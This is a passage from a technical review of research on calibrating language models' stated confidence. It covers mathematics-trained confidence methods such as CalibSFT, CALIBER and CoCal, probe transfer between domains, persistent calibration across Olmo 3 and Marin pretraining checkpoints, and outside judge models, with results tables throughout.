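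After training, 20% of Llama's GSM8K solutions contained a check such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%, as counted by GPT-4.1. Its solutions also became longer, especially those followed by low stated confidence. No training example had shown the model how to check a solution or rewarded it for checking.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
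| Llama, GSM8K | 68.7% to 71.3% | 0.21 to 0.06 | 0.51 to 0.81 | 227 to 289 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 41.2% to 56.6% | 0.47 to 0.18 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 417 to 559 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% to 69.5% | 0.23 to 0.06 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 211 to 293 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 67.9% to 69.6% | 0.19 to 0.06 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 250 to 292 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 55.0% to 56.4% | 0.38 to 0.26 | 0.60 to 0.60 | 445 to 478 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% to 56.8% | 0.17 to 0.11 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 106 to 115 |

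Training the confidence number probably affects the solution because the model uses the same weights for both. The LoRA weights trained to predict the number also change how the model processes each step of its solution, and the resulting activations determine which words it writes next. If training makes signs of a mistake more prominent in those activations, the model may become more likely to write text that usually follows a mistake, such as a second calculation. This is a guess, since Jang and colleagues did not examine the activations.

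To test whether the labels mattered, they trained Llama on random ones. Its GSM8K solutions were then 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Most of the 62-token increase with real labels therefore depended on the labels carrying information about correctness. ECE was about 0.11 with random labels, only 0.05 higher than with real ones and roughly half the untrained model's 0.21. Much of the improvement in ECE evidently came from stating lower confidence in general.

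It is less certain that the checking caused the gains in accuracy. The gains on GSM8K are small enough to be chance. Llama's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance, but part of it could come from following the required answer format better. Jang and colleagues also saw some low-confidence solutions get stuck in long, repetitive loops, so some of the extra length was useless.

Jang and colleagues then had Llama state its confidence before solving each GSM8K problem, and told it to try another approach when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 55 percentage points on the 143 problems with a stated confidence of 10%. This impressive gain is hard to reconcile with good calibration. If the model could solve more than half of these problems on a second try, its stated confidence was too low, unless the new prompt made it much better at mathematics.

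Li, Wu and colleagues found much smaller gains in a similar test. When their trained Qwen revised the answers it had given less than 50% confidence, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA. Passing doubtful answers to a stronger model worked better. They sent between 100 and 400 of Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for correction. Final accuracy was up to 9.3% higher on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% higher on TruthfulQA when they chose those answers by the trained model's confidence instead of the untrained model's.

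## Training reasoning models on mathematics alone

Mathematics is a convenient source of graded answers because a program can check each final answer against a reference, but it is a narrow one. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K, its confidence on factual questions became better calibrated but did not better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with CalibSFT, which fine-tunes the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on 34,900 of its own graded solutions to mathematics problems. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training on fixed example texts. They designed CalibSFT as preparation for reinforcement learning, but they also tested the model after the supervised stage alone, on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

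### Half success rate, half grade

The problems come from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. Qwen3-8B wrote 50 solutions to each of 36,915 training problems, and a program graded them. Wang and colleagues then replaced the confidence that the model had written after each solution with

target = ½ × (share of the 50 solutions that are right) + ½ × (this solution's grade, 1 or 0)

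Suppose 30 of the 50 solutions to a problem are right. A right solution gets a target of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and a wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. Averaged over all 50 solutions, the target is 0.6, the same as the success rate.

The success rate alone would give all 50 solutions the same target, so training would not teach the model to lower its confidence in the wrong ones. The grade alone would produce only targets of 0 and 1. With equal weights, right solutions always have targets above 0.5 and wrong ones always have targets below it. More weight on the success rate would sometimes give a wrong solution to an easy problem a higher target than a right solution to a hard one.

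Wang and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, mixing the success rate into the target still leaves the expected loss lowest at the problem's true success rate. But the proof covers a loss computed on the number, and CalibSFT uses the ordinary next-token loss, whose weakness Li, Wu and colleagues had set out to avoid. If the model can't tell which solutions to the example problem are right, it learns to write 0.80 about 60% of the time and 0.30 the rest of the time. Its expected Brier score is then 0.30, compared with 0.24 for always writing 0.6. With plain targets of 0 and 1 the score would be 0.48, so the mixed target removes most of the added error.

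### Balanced targets

Qwen3-8B either always or never solved many of the problems, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. A model trained on them would write 0.00 or 1.00 most of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the solutions by target and kept 349 for each of the 100 possible values.

Balancing pulls the average confidence target toward 0.5. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has targets of 0.95 for right solutions and 0.45 for wrong ones. After balancing, the two targets are equally common, so the average target for such problems is 0.70 instead of 0.90. For problems that the model solves 10% of the time, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Unless the model can tell its right solutions from its wrong ones, it learns to be underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones.

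In a comparison on mathematics, balancing lowered the ECE from 0.164 to 0.142 but slightly worsened the Brier score (0.166 to 0.173) and the AUROC (0.817 to 0.799). Its clear benefit was a wider range of confidences, with the share at the two extremes falling from 76% to 14%. Wang and colleagues wanted this range because the later reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model writes.

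### Imitating only the correct solutions

Each training text contains the working, the answer and the new confidence. The model learns to write all three when the solution is right, but only the confidence when it is wrong, because imitating the working would teach it to make the same mistakes. The loss has two equally weighted parts, one for the working and answer and one for the confidence, so that the long solutions don't outweigh the few tokens that state the confidence.

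Imitating wrong solutions did little of the expected harm to accuracy. When Wang and colleagues let the model imitate them as well as correct ones, it got 58.5% of the mathematics questions right, the same as with CalibSFT. Excluding wrong solutions from imitation improved the model's confidence estimates, lowering ECE from 0.169 to 0.142 and raising AUROC from 0.767 to 0.799.

Training on the confidence alone, without any working, was much worse for accuracy, which fell from 59.3% before training to 43.6%. Jang and colleagues had also trained only the confidence number, but their models became more accurate, so this kind of training can evidently either improve or harm a model's reasoning.

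### Better calibration and worse ranking outside mathematics

Seven of the eight other benchmarks contain questions about facts or text passages: HotpotQA, MuSiQue, TriviaQA, NQOpen, PopQA, WebQuestions and DROP. The eighth, LiveBenchReasoning, contains reasoning puzzles. The table gives averages for the supervised stage alone, with the scores a model of the same accuracy would get by always stating 50% confidence.

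| Benchmarks and confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.332 |
| Mathematics, after CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.173 |
| Mathematics, always 50% | 58.5% | 0.166 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Others, before training | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
| Others, after CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 | 0.292 |
| Others, always 50% | 46.4% | 0.179 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

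Calibration and discrimination both improved on mathematics. On the other benchmarks, calibration error (ECE) fell by almost half, but discrimination (AUROC) also dropped. On code, by contrast, tuning improved discrimination but left calibration poor.

Outside mathematics, a general lowering of confidence could produce the whole ECE gain. The untrained model mostly states high confidence but gets fewer than half of these questions right. Always stating 50% would give an ECE of 0.179, lower than the trained model's 0.255, and a better Brier score. On mathematics, always stating 50% also gives a fairly low ECE, but its Brier score is far worse than the trained model's, so the trained model's confidence there carries information about individual answers.

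Results on the individual benchmarks fit this explanation. Calibration improved most where the model was usually wrong. On PopQA, where its accuracy was 21%, ECE fell from 0.641 to 0.257. Lowering the model's confidence made that confidence less accurate on benchmarks where it was usually right. On DROP, where its accuracy was about 80%, the Brier score rose from 0.182 to 0.333. Even on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark where its accuracy was 95%, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306.

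The trained model's confidence varies between datasets. Its accuracy and ECE imply that its mean confidence was at least 64% on GSM8K and at most 47% on PopQA. The difference in mean confidence could therefore be as small as 17 points, while the difference in accuracy is 74 points.

AUROC fell on all seven benchmarks of questions about facts and passages, most on TriviaQA (0.758 to 0.641) and PopQA (0.749 to 0.643). It rose only on LiveBenchReasoning, from 0.618 to 0.699. One possible reason is that failed solutions to mathematics problems and puzzles often show signs of trouble, such as an abandoned attempt or a result that fails a check, while a misremembered fact, such as a birthplace, may show none.

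### A smaller run that kept its ranking

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to the limited generalization of supervised training. Another of their experiments suggests that the drop depends on the details of the training. To choose the weights in the target, they trained on a smaller set of 5,400 solutions, with one right and one wrong solution to each of 2,700 problems that the model solved only some of the time.

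| Weight on success rate | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: others | Brier score: mathematics | Brier score: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (grade only) | 0.681 | 0.592 | 0.325 | 0.389 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.669 | 0.188 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.678 | 0.177 | 0.308 |
| 0.75 | 0.759 | 0.658 | 0.200 | 0.284 |
| 1 (success rate only) | 0.733 | 0.572 | 0.199 | 0.357 |

With equal weights, the AUROC on the eight other benchmarks was 0.678, slightly above the untrained model's 0.657 and well above the 0.612 from the full run. The smaller run used the same kind of target and the same source of problems, but it had fewer solutions, fewer updates (80 instead of 180) and no problems at the extremes of difficulty. Any of these differences could explain the higher AUROC. Training on mathematics therefore doesn't have to damage the ranking on other questions. At every weight, though, the Brier score outside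 mathematics was still worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

Combining the two halves of the target seems to matter more outside mathematics. Using the success rate alone as the target gave a higher AUROC than the untrained model's on mathematics, but the worst AUROC in the table on the other benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to further train the model from the full supervised run on the same mathematics problems, rewarding right answers and penalizing the squared error of the stated confidence. On the eight other benchmarks, this raised the AUROC to 0.713 and lowered the ECE to 0.182 and the Brier score to 0.232. Four other reinforcement learning methods gave AUROCs from 0.630 to 0.739.

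### Two confidences from mathematics, tested on science and facts

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also trained only on mathematics, but used reinforcement learning to teach confidence. It used models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and a training set of 30,000 problems with numerical answers. CalibSFT combines the success rate and the grade in one number, whereas CALIBER has the model write two. The first, written before the model starts reasoning, is the probability that it will solve the problem, and the reward compares this with its success rate over several attempts. The second, written after the model answers, is the probability that the answer is right, and the reward compares this with the answer's grade.

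Finlay and colleagues tested the second number on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that their models nearly always got wrong). The last column gives the Brier score a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy on that test set as its confidence for every question.

| Model and test set | Accuracy after | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
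|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 to 0.093 | 0.584 to 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 to 0.082 | 0.763 to 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 to 0.296 | 0.592 to 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 to 0.025 | 0.626 to 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 to 0.111 | 0.597 to 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 to 0.399 | 0.583 to 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

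AUROC rose clearly in five of the six rows. On TriviaQA, both models also beat the constant by a wide margin, which they could not have done just by lowering their confidence overall. This is good evidence that training on graded mathematics answers can improve a model's confidence estimates for factual answers.

The 7B model's result on GPQA is the closest to CalibSFT's. Its ECE fell by more than three-quarters with no change in AUROC, and its Brier score was slightly worse than that of the constant. This test used only 198 GPQA questions, so a difference of a few points in AUROC could easily go undetected. On SimpleQA, both models ranked their answers better than before but remained far too confident, because the mathematics training had not prepared them for a task with 5% accuracy.

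The mixed target is unlikely to have caused the worse ranking in CalibSFT. Finlay and colleagues also trained both models to state a single confidence after the answer, with the same half-and-half target, and AUROC rose on all three test sets for both models. The supervised method and the choice of training examples are therefore more likely causes.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the grade trained the first number and the success rate trained the second. The swap hardly changed the 7B model's ECE on mathematics (from 0.028 to 0.024), but raised it from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA.

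### A separate network trained on mathematics

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer network to predict from a language model's activations whether a finished answer is right. Their method, CoCal, does not adjust the model's written confidence. They used Qwen3-8B without its extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR problems produced about 246,000 graded solutions, which the network could use without any further generation or grading.

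On five mathematics benchmarks, the network had an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.884. The table compares the network with other signals on five sets of factual questions.

| Confidence on factual questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, before reinforcement learning | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Probability of "True", untrained | 0.531 | 0.694 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, untrained | 0.559 | 0.717 |
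| Agreement among ten samples, untrained | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Same network, trained on the final model's answers | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal | 0.104 | 0.725 |

Calibration carried over almost perfectly on average, and this time a general lowering of confidence doesn't explain the result. Always stating 50% would have given an ECE of about 0.22. The network's mean confidence was 35% on SQuAD, where the model was right 32% of the time, and 33% on ComplexWebQuestions, where the model was right 34% of the time.

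The training target in this version of CoCal may have happened to help on factual questions. A right answer's target is the success rate on its question, and a wrong answer's target is 0. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the average target is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is too low. This bias suits factual questions on which models tend to be overconfident. But Ni and colleagues also trained the network on plain grades, which don't have this bias, and still got ECEs of 0.074 on SQuAD and 0.044 on ComplexWebQuestions.

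Discrimination carried over less well. AUROC fell from 0.884 on mathematics to 0.725 on factual questions, about the same as for the untrained model's token probabilities and slightly below the score for agreement among ten samples. For factual questions, the mathematics training seems to have given the model a usable confidence scale more than any new ability to spot errors.

The source of the mathematics answers also mattered. CoCal trained on solutions from every stage of the reinforcement learning, including early stages when the model made more mistakes. Ni and colleagues trained a second network of the same kind on an equal number of solutions to the same problems, all written by the final model. CoCal's AUROC was slightly higher on mathematics (0.884 against 0.876), and the gap was larger on factual questions (0.725 against 0.651). Training on more varied solutions can therefore help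 calibration carry over to other domains even when every training question comes from one domain, although the two networks also saw their data in a different order.

Ni and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning agree with the others. Two methods that used it to train written confidence on mathematics raised the AUROC of that confidence on factual questions from 0.580 to 0.666 and 0.624. The written confidence was still much too high, with ECEs of 0.354 and 0.483.

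Some of the apparent overconfidence on factual questions may come from the grading. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B got 54% of WebQuestions right in Ni and colleagues' test but only 22% in Wang and colleagues' test, which required an exact match with the full set of reference answers. The prompts also differed, and only Wang and colleagues let the model reason at length. Still, a stated confidence that looks reasonable under one grader can look 30 points too high under another.

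### Probes that failed between domains

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, got a much worse result with simpler predictors. Kale trained linear probes on activations taken from five open models before they answered, using 25 to 500 examples from factual, logic or mathematics questions. Some probes learned from labels marking answers as right or wrong, while others learned to reproduce the confidence of a second probe that used activations from after the answer.

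After training on 500 examples, the probes trained on labels had an ECE of 0.29 to 0.34, depending on the model, on a new dataset from the same domain. The probes that imitated the later confidence did somewhat better, at 0.25 to 0.31. When tested on a different domain, both kinds had an average ECE of 0.55 to 0.63, and more training examples did not steadily improve it. These averages cover every pair of domains, so they don't show how probes trained on mathematics did.

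An ECE near 0.6 is very bad. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, so always stating 50% would give an ECE of at most 0.15. Most of the probes' confidences must have been far from the truth, probably close to 0 or 1. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, and if the activations all shift when the questions change from mathematics to trivia, the sum can move so far that every answer gets nearly the same extreme confidence. This would ruin calibration but could leave the ranking of answers intact. Kale reports only ECE for these tests, so we don't know whether the ranking carried over.

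Kale's probes judge before the answer exists, but that can explain only part of their failure between domains. Ni and colleagues trained a version of their network that used only the activations at the end of the question. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.268 and its AUROC was 0.650. Both were worse than with the answer included, but the ECE was still less than half that of Kale's probes between domains. Kale's much smaller training sets are a likelier cause, since a probe trained on at most 500 examples can easily fit features that predict correctness in only one domain.

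## When the model's knowledge changes after confidence training

In most of the experiments so far, the same version of a model produced both the graded answers used for training and the answers used for testing. But developers keep training their models, and a model may learn the answer to a question it used to get wrong. Its confidence on that question should then rise. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, use the term persistent calibration for confidence that, without new labels, keeps matching what a model knows as its knowledge changes.

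The researchers tested how confidence training holds up as a model's knowledge changes, using Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Marin 8B, open models that come with checkpoints from pretraining. For Olmo 3, they trained confidence on checkpoints 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through the main stage of pretraining and tested it at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three available checkpoints and tested on the last three. The models learned a lot in between. For example, Olmo 3 32B got 68.5% of TriviaQA questions right at the 30% checkpoint and 77.7% at the last one.

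For training data, Wang and colleagues had each checkpoint answer 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and, in separate runs, 5,000 from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT 5.4 graded the answers. Wang and colleagues then trained a set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, that makes the model rate a proposed answer from 0 to 9. The confidence is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

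To test the adapter, they attached it unchanged to the later checkpoints. It is surprising that this works at all, because the cosine similarity between Olmo 3 7B's weights at 10% and at 100% is only 0.37. They also trained an adapter on graded answers from the later checkpoints to show how much better the confidence could be with up-to-date labels. The two are called the early-trained and late-trained adapters below.

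### Contrast sets

A high AUROC on a later checkpoint doesn't show that the model's confidence has changed with its knowledge, because most questions that one checkpoint gets right are also easy for the next. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues had an early checkpoint rate its confidence in its own answers, then reused those ratings for later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. On TriviaQA, the reused ratings had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84, although they contained no information about the later checkpoints or their answers.

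They therefore built a contrast set for each pair of checkpoints, containing the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Judging a question's difficulty can't help tell which checkpoint is right, because both are given the same question. The copied numbers have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a contrast set.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia. An early checkpoint answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 0.4, and a later one answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.8. Because the question is in the contrast set, we know that exactly one answer is right, and the two confidences have to be adjusted for that. If the two outcomes are independent, the possibilities are

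- only the early answer is right: 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08
- only the later answer is right: 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48

Dividing each by their sum, 0.56, gives normalized confidences of 0.14 and 0.86. In general, confidences p₁ and p₂ become

p₁(1 − p₂) / Z and p₂(1 − p₁) / Z, where Z = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Without this step, well-calibrated confidence would look miscalibrated on a contrast set. Suppose two checkpoints are each right 80% of the time and always report 80% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated over all questions, but half of the answers in a contrast set are wrong by construction, so 80% would look far too high there. The formula converts both values to 0.5.

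Two checkpoints of one model are not really independent, since the later one retains most of the earlier one's knowledge. The formula needs only a weaker assumption, that when exactly one checkpoint answers correctly, the relative probabilities of it being the earlier or the later one are the same as under independence. Wang and colleagues also tried a conversion fitted to the test data, and the late-trained adapters still performed better in every case.

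### Results on the later checkpoints

The table gives AUROCs for both adapters and for self-consistency, which needs no training. Self-consistency here is the total probability of all wordings of the model's top answer among the ten most probable replies found by a search.

| Model and dataset | All questions: early-trained | All questions: late-trained | All questions: self-consistency | Contrast: early-trained | Contrast: late-trained | Contrast: self-consistency |
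|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.733 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.823 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.808 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.741 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.760 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.840 | 0.754 |

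For Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, the early-trained adapter was 0.04 behind the late-trained one across all questions but 0.14 behind on the contrast sets, so most of the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary test.

The contrast-set AUROCs can be misleading because models mostly gain knowledge as they train. Olmo 3 32B's 40% and 100% checkpoints differed on 707 TriviaQA questions, and the later one was right on 551 of them. A rule that always favors the later checkpoint, regardless of the question, has an average contrast-set AUROC of 0.712 for this model, higher than the early-trained adapter's 0.688.

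Wang and colleagues also report a measure that gives equal weight to the questions the model learned and the questions it forgot, so that this rule scores no better than chance. By this measure, the right answer got the higher confidence 64% of the time with the early-trained adapter and 69% with the late-trained one, compared with 62% and 74% without the equal weighting. More than half of the early-trained adapter's shortfall therefore came from not raising confidence enough overall as the model improved, and the rest came from being less sensitive to which facts had changed.

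Self-consistency always reflects the current model. It did about as well as the late-trained adapter on the full set of questions, but its AUROCs on the contrast sets were 0.02 to 0.11 lower. Fitting a curve to convert its values into accuracies brought its ECE on the full set below 0.03, but changed its contrast-set AUROCs by at most 0.005.

The early-trained adapter stayed well calibrated for Olmo 3 7B, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04 on all questions. Its ECE was higher for Olmo 3 32B (0.06) and for Marin (0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.13 on Jeopardy). Marin's accuracy on Jeopardy was only about 4 percentage points higher at the later checkpoints than at the early ones, so the change in base rate can't explain all of that error.

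In a further test, Wang and colleagues had the last of the early checkpoints, with its adapter, rate the later checkpoints' answers. For Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, these ratings had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.688 when each checkpoint rated its own answers. For Marin on Jeopardy, they reached 0.843, higher even than the late-trained adapter's 0.825. The early-trained adapter beat both the early checkpoint's ratings and the copied numbers in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, while self-consistency beat its own equivalents of both in five.

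The outdated judge probably works like a third vote. Checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so even a judge that would have answered the question wrongly may rate the right answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's error. It can then pick the better of two answers without any information about the later checkpoints' knowledge.

### Training on several checkpoints

Wang and colleagues used all of the early checkpoints together to train the early-trained adapters in the table. They also trained adapters on the last early checkpoint alone. The final two columns below use the measure that weights learned and forgotten questions equally.

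| Model and dataset | Contrast AUROC: one checkpoint | Contrast AUROC: several | Right answer favored: one checkpoint | Right answer favored: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.750 | 0.748 | 67% | 67% |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.642 | 0.806 | 61% | 61% |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.673 | 0.688 | 63% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.808 | 0.821 | 72% | 74% |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.562 | 0.759 | 62% | 70% |
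| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.728 | 0.757 | 66% | 70% |

Training on several checkpoints clearly helped on Jeopardy. On TriviaQA, only Marin gained much, and that gain disappears when learned and forgotten questions are weighted equally. The adapter had evidently learned to assign higher confidence to later checkpoints, which is useful, but it was no better at identifying which facts had changed.

Using several checkpoints also provides more graded answers than using one. To separate this benefit from that of training with several sets of weights, Wang and colleagues ran further tests with late-trained adapters on Olmo 3 7B. They concluded that most of the gain comes from using several sets of weights, but the evidence is weak. On Jeopardy, the contrast-set AUROC was 0.841 for a shared adapter trained with all the weights but only one checkpoint's answers, 0.833 for separate adapters each trained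 with one set of weights but all checkpoints' answers, and 0.855 for the full method. All three favored the right answer 75% to 76% of the time.

### Forward and backward transfer

It matters a great deal whether an adapter is moved to an earlier or a later checkpoint. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on single checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and tested each adapter on the other checkpoints, using all TriviaQA questions and one training run per checkpoint.

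| Adapter trained at | AUROC at the 10% checkpoint | AUROC at the 100% checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% of pretraining | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The adapter trained 10% of the way through pretraining still worked at the end, but the adapter trained at the end did badly on the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features a network develops early tend to persist, while a late adapter can rely on features that did not exist earlier. They also trained ten adapters per checkpoint with different random seeds. The adapters' effects on the model's activations varied more at later checkpoints, as expected if more features are available there.

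This asymmetry is convenient for developers, who usually want to carry confidence training over to a newer model. It also shows that two adapters can score almost the same on one checkpoint (0.870 and 0.885) and behave very differently on another.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an adapter could be good on one checkpoint and useless on the next. They trained a single adapter on two checkpoints at once, with real labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later one. AUROC generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but stayed the same on the earlier one. If the same features had to produce good confidence on both, the random labels would have hurt the adapter's performance on the earlier checkpoint too.

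They conclude that a vast number of confidence functions fit any one checkpoint equally well, but only some depend on what the model knows in a way that carries over to other checkpoints. Graded answers from a single checkpoint can't distinguish the two kinds. The random-label test proves only that there are functions that don't carry over, since its labels pushed the adapter toward one. The two adapters in the table are better evidence that ordinary training can find such functions, though only in the backward direction.

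### From quiz questions to biomedicine

Up-to-date labels helped much less when the subject changed. Wang and colleagues took the adapters trained on TriviaQA or Jeopardy and tested them on 2,719 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with questions such as which disease the drug delamanid treats. The table averages the results over the three models and both training datasets.

| Confidence | Quiz questions: AUROC, all | Quiz questions: AUROC, contrast | BioASQ: AUROC, all | BioASQ: AUROC, contrast |
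|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-trained adapter | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Late-trained adapter | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Self-consistency | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The late-trained adapter lost its lead on the BioASQ contrast sets. The early-trained adapter scores better in the table mainly because of Marin, where it generally gave later checkpoints higher confidence. With learned and forgotten questions weighted equally, the right answer got the higher confidence 58% of the time with the early-trained adapter, 59% with the late-trained one and 58% with self-consistency. On quiz questions, the figures were 68%, 71% and 66%.

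Self-consistency, which involves no training, also got worse on BioASQ, so these questions are probably harder to judge. But the late-trained adapter's advantage shrank there too, so whatever it had learned about the later checkpoints' knowledge seems to have applied mostly to quiz questions.

### The case for an outside judge

If good confidence estimates don't depend on self-knowledge, a separate model could rate the answers of each new version of a model without access to its internals. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the checkpoint study, had argued for this approach. They call their shared predictor, the Qwen3-8B trained on graded answers from eight models, a Generalized Correctness Model.

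Some of their evidence involves no training. They had each of five models judge the answers of all five, using the judge's probability of "yes" as the confidence score. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. Its AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers was 0.844, while Mistral's on its own answers was 0.633. Kapoor and colleagues had seen the same pattern when Mistral judged LLaMA-2's answers. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a stronger model would answer correctly without seeing its answer, using only a smaller model's embeddings of the question. With smaller models about the size of Llama3-8B, AUROCs reached up to 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. These predictors carried over poorly between datasets.

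The Generalized Correctness Model trained on MMLU was also less well calibrated on TriviaQA, so Xiao and colleagues trained another on both datasets together.

| Answering model and test set | AUROC: trained on that dataset | AUROC: trained on both | ECE: trained on that dataset | ECE: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Gemma3-27B, MMLU | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
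| Llama3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| Gemma3-27B, TriviaQA | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

One predictor can evidently handle both kinds of question and rank answers slightly better, although its calibration for Llama on TriviaQA got worse. But joint training used labels from both test datasets, so the gains don't show how well the predictor would do on a new dataset. The four-task run by Kadavath and colleagues has the same limitation.

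Much of the predictor's skill comes from checking answers against its own knowledge. On MMLU, showing it the chosen option raised its accuracy at predicting correctness from 72.0% to 78.9%, a larger gain than for predictors trained on one model's answers. It also learns each model's track record. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answering model's name from the prompt, accuracy fell to 76.3%. Both sources of skill could fail as the answering model improves, because the track record goes out of date and the answering model may learn facts that the predictor hasn't learned.

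Wang and colleagues tested the TriviaQA version on their contrast sets, showing it only the question and the answer.

| Model and dataset | Contrast AUROC: outside judge | Contrast AUROC: late-trained adapter | Right answer favored: outside judge | Right answer favored: early-trained adapter | Right answer favored: late-trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.795 | 72% | 67% | 69% |
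| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.840 | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.727 | 0.827 | 67% | 64% | 69% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.849 | 0.855 | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.734 | 0.825 | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.759 | 0.840 | 69% | 70% | 74% |

The outside judge, Qwen3-8B, matched the late-trained adapter on Olmo 3 7B but fell well behind it on the other two models. Qwen3-8B gets more of those models' contrast-set questions wrong, so it is less able to recognize the right answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed outside judge can't keep a model calibrated as the model improves.

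That seems right in the long run, but the AUROCs understate how well the outside judge did here. It can't see which checkpoint wrote an answer, so it can't raise its AUROC by favoring later ones. When learned and forgotten questions count equally, it was never more than 6 points behind the late-trained adapter, and it beat the early-trained adapter in four of six cases. Someone with labels only from an older version of a model would have done about as well with the outside judge.

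Its success also shows that a high score on a contrast set does not prove self-knowledge. Contrast sets rule out question difficulty as an explanation for the score, but the two checkpoints give different answers, so a judge that knows the correct answer can tell them apart without access to either checkpoint.

### A small private signal for facts

If we predict a model's success before it answers, we have no answer to check. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the end of the question to predict whether a given model would get it right, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations for the same question.

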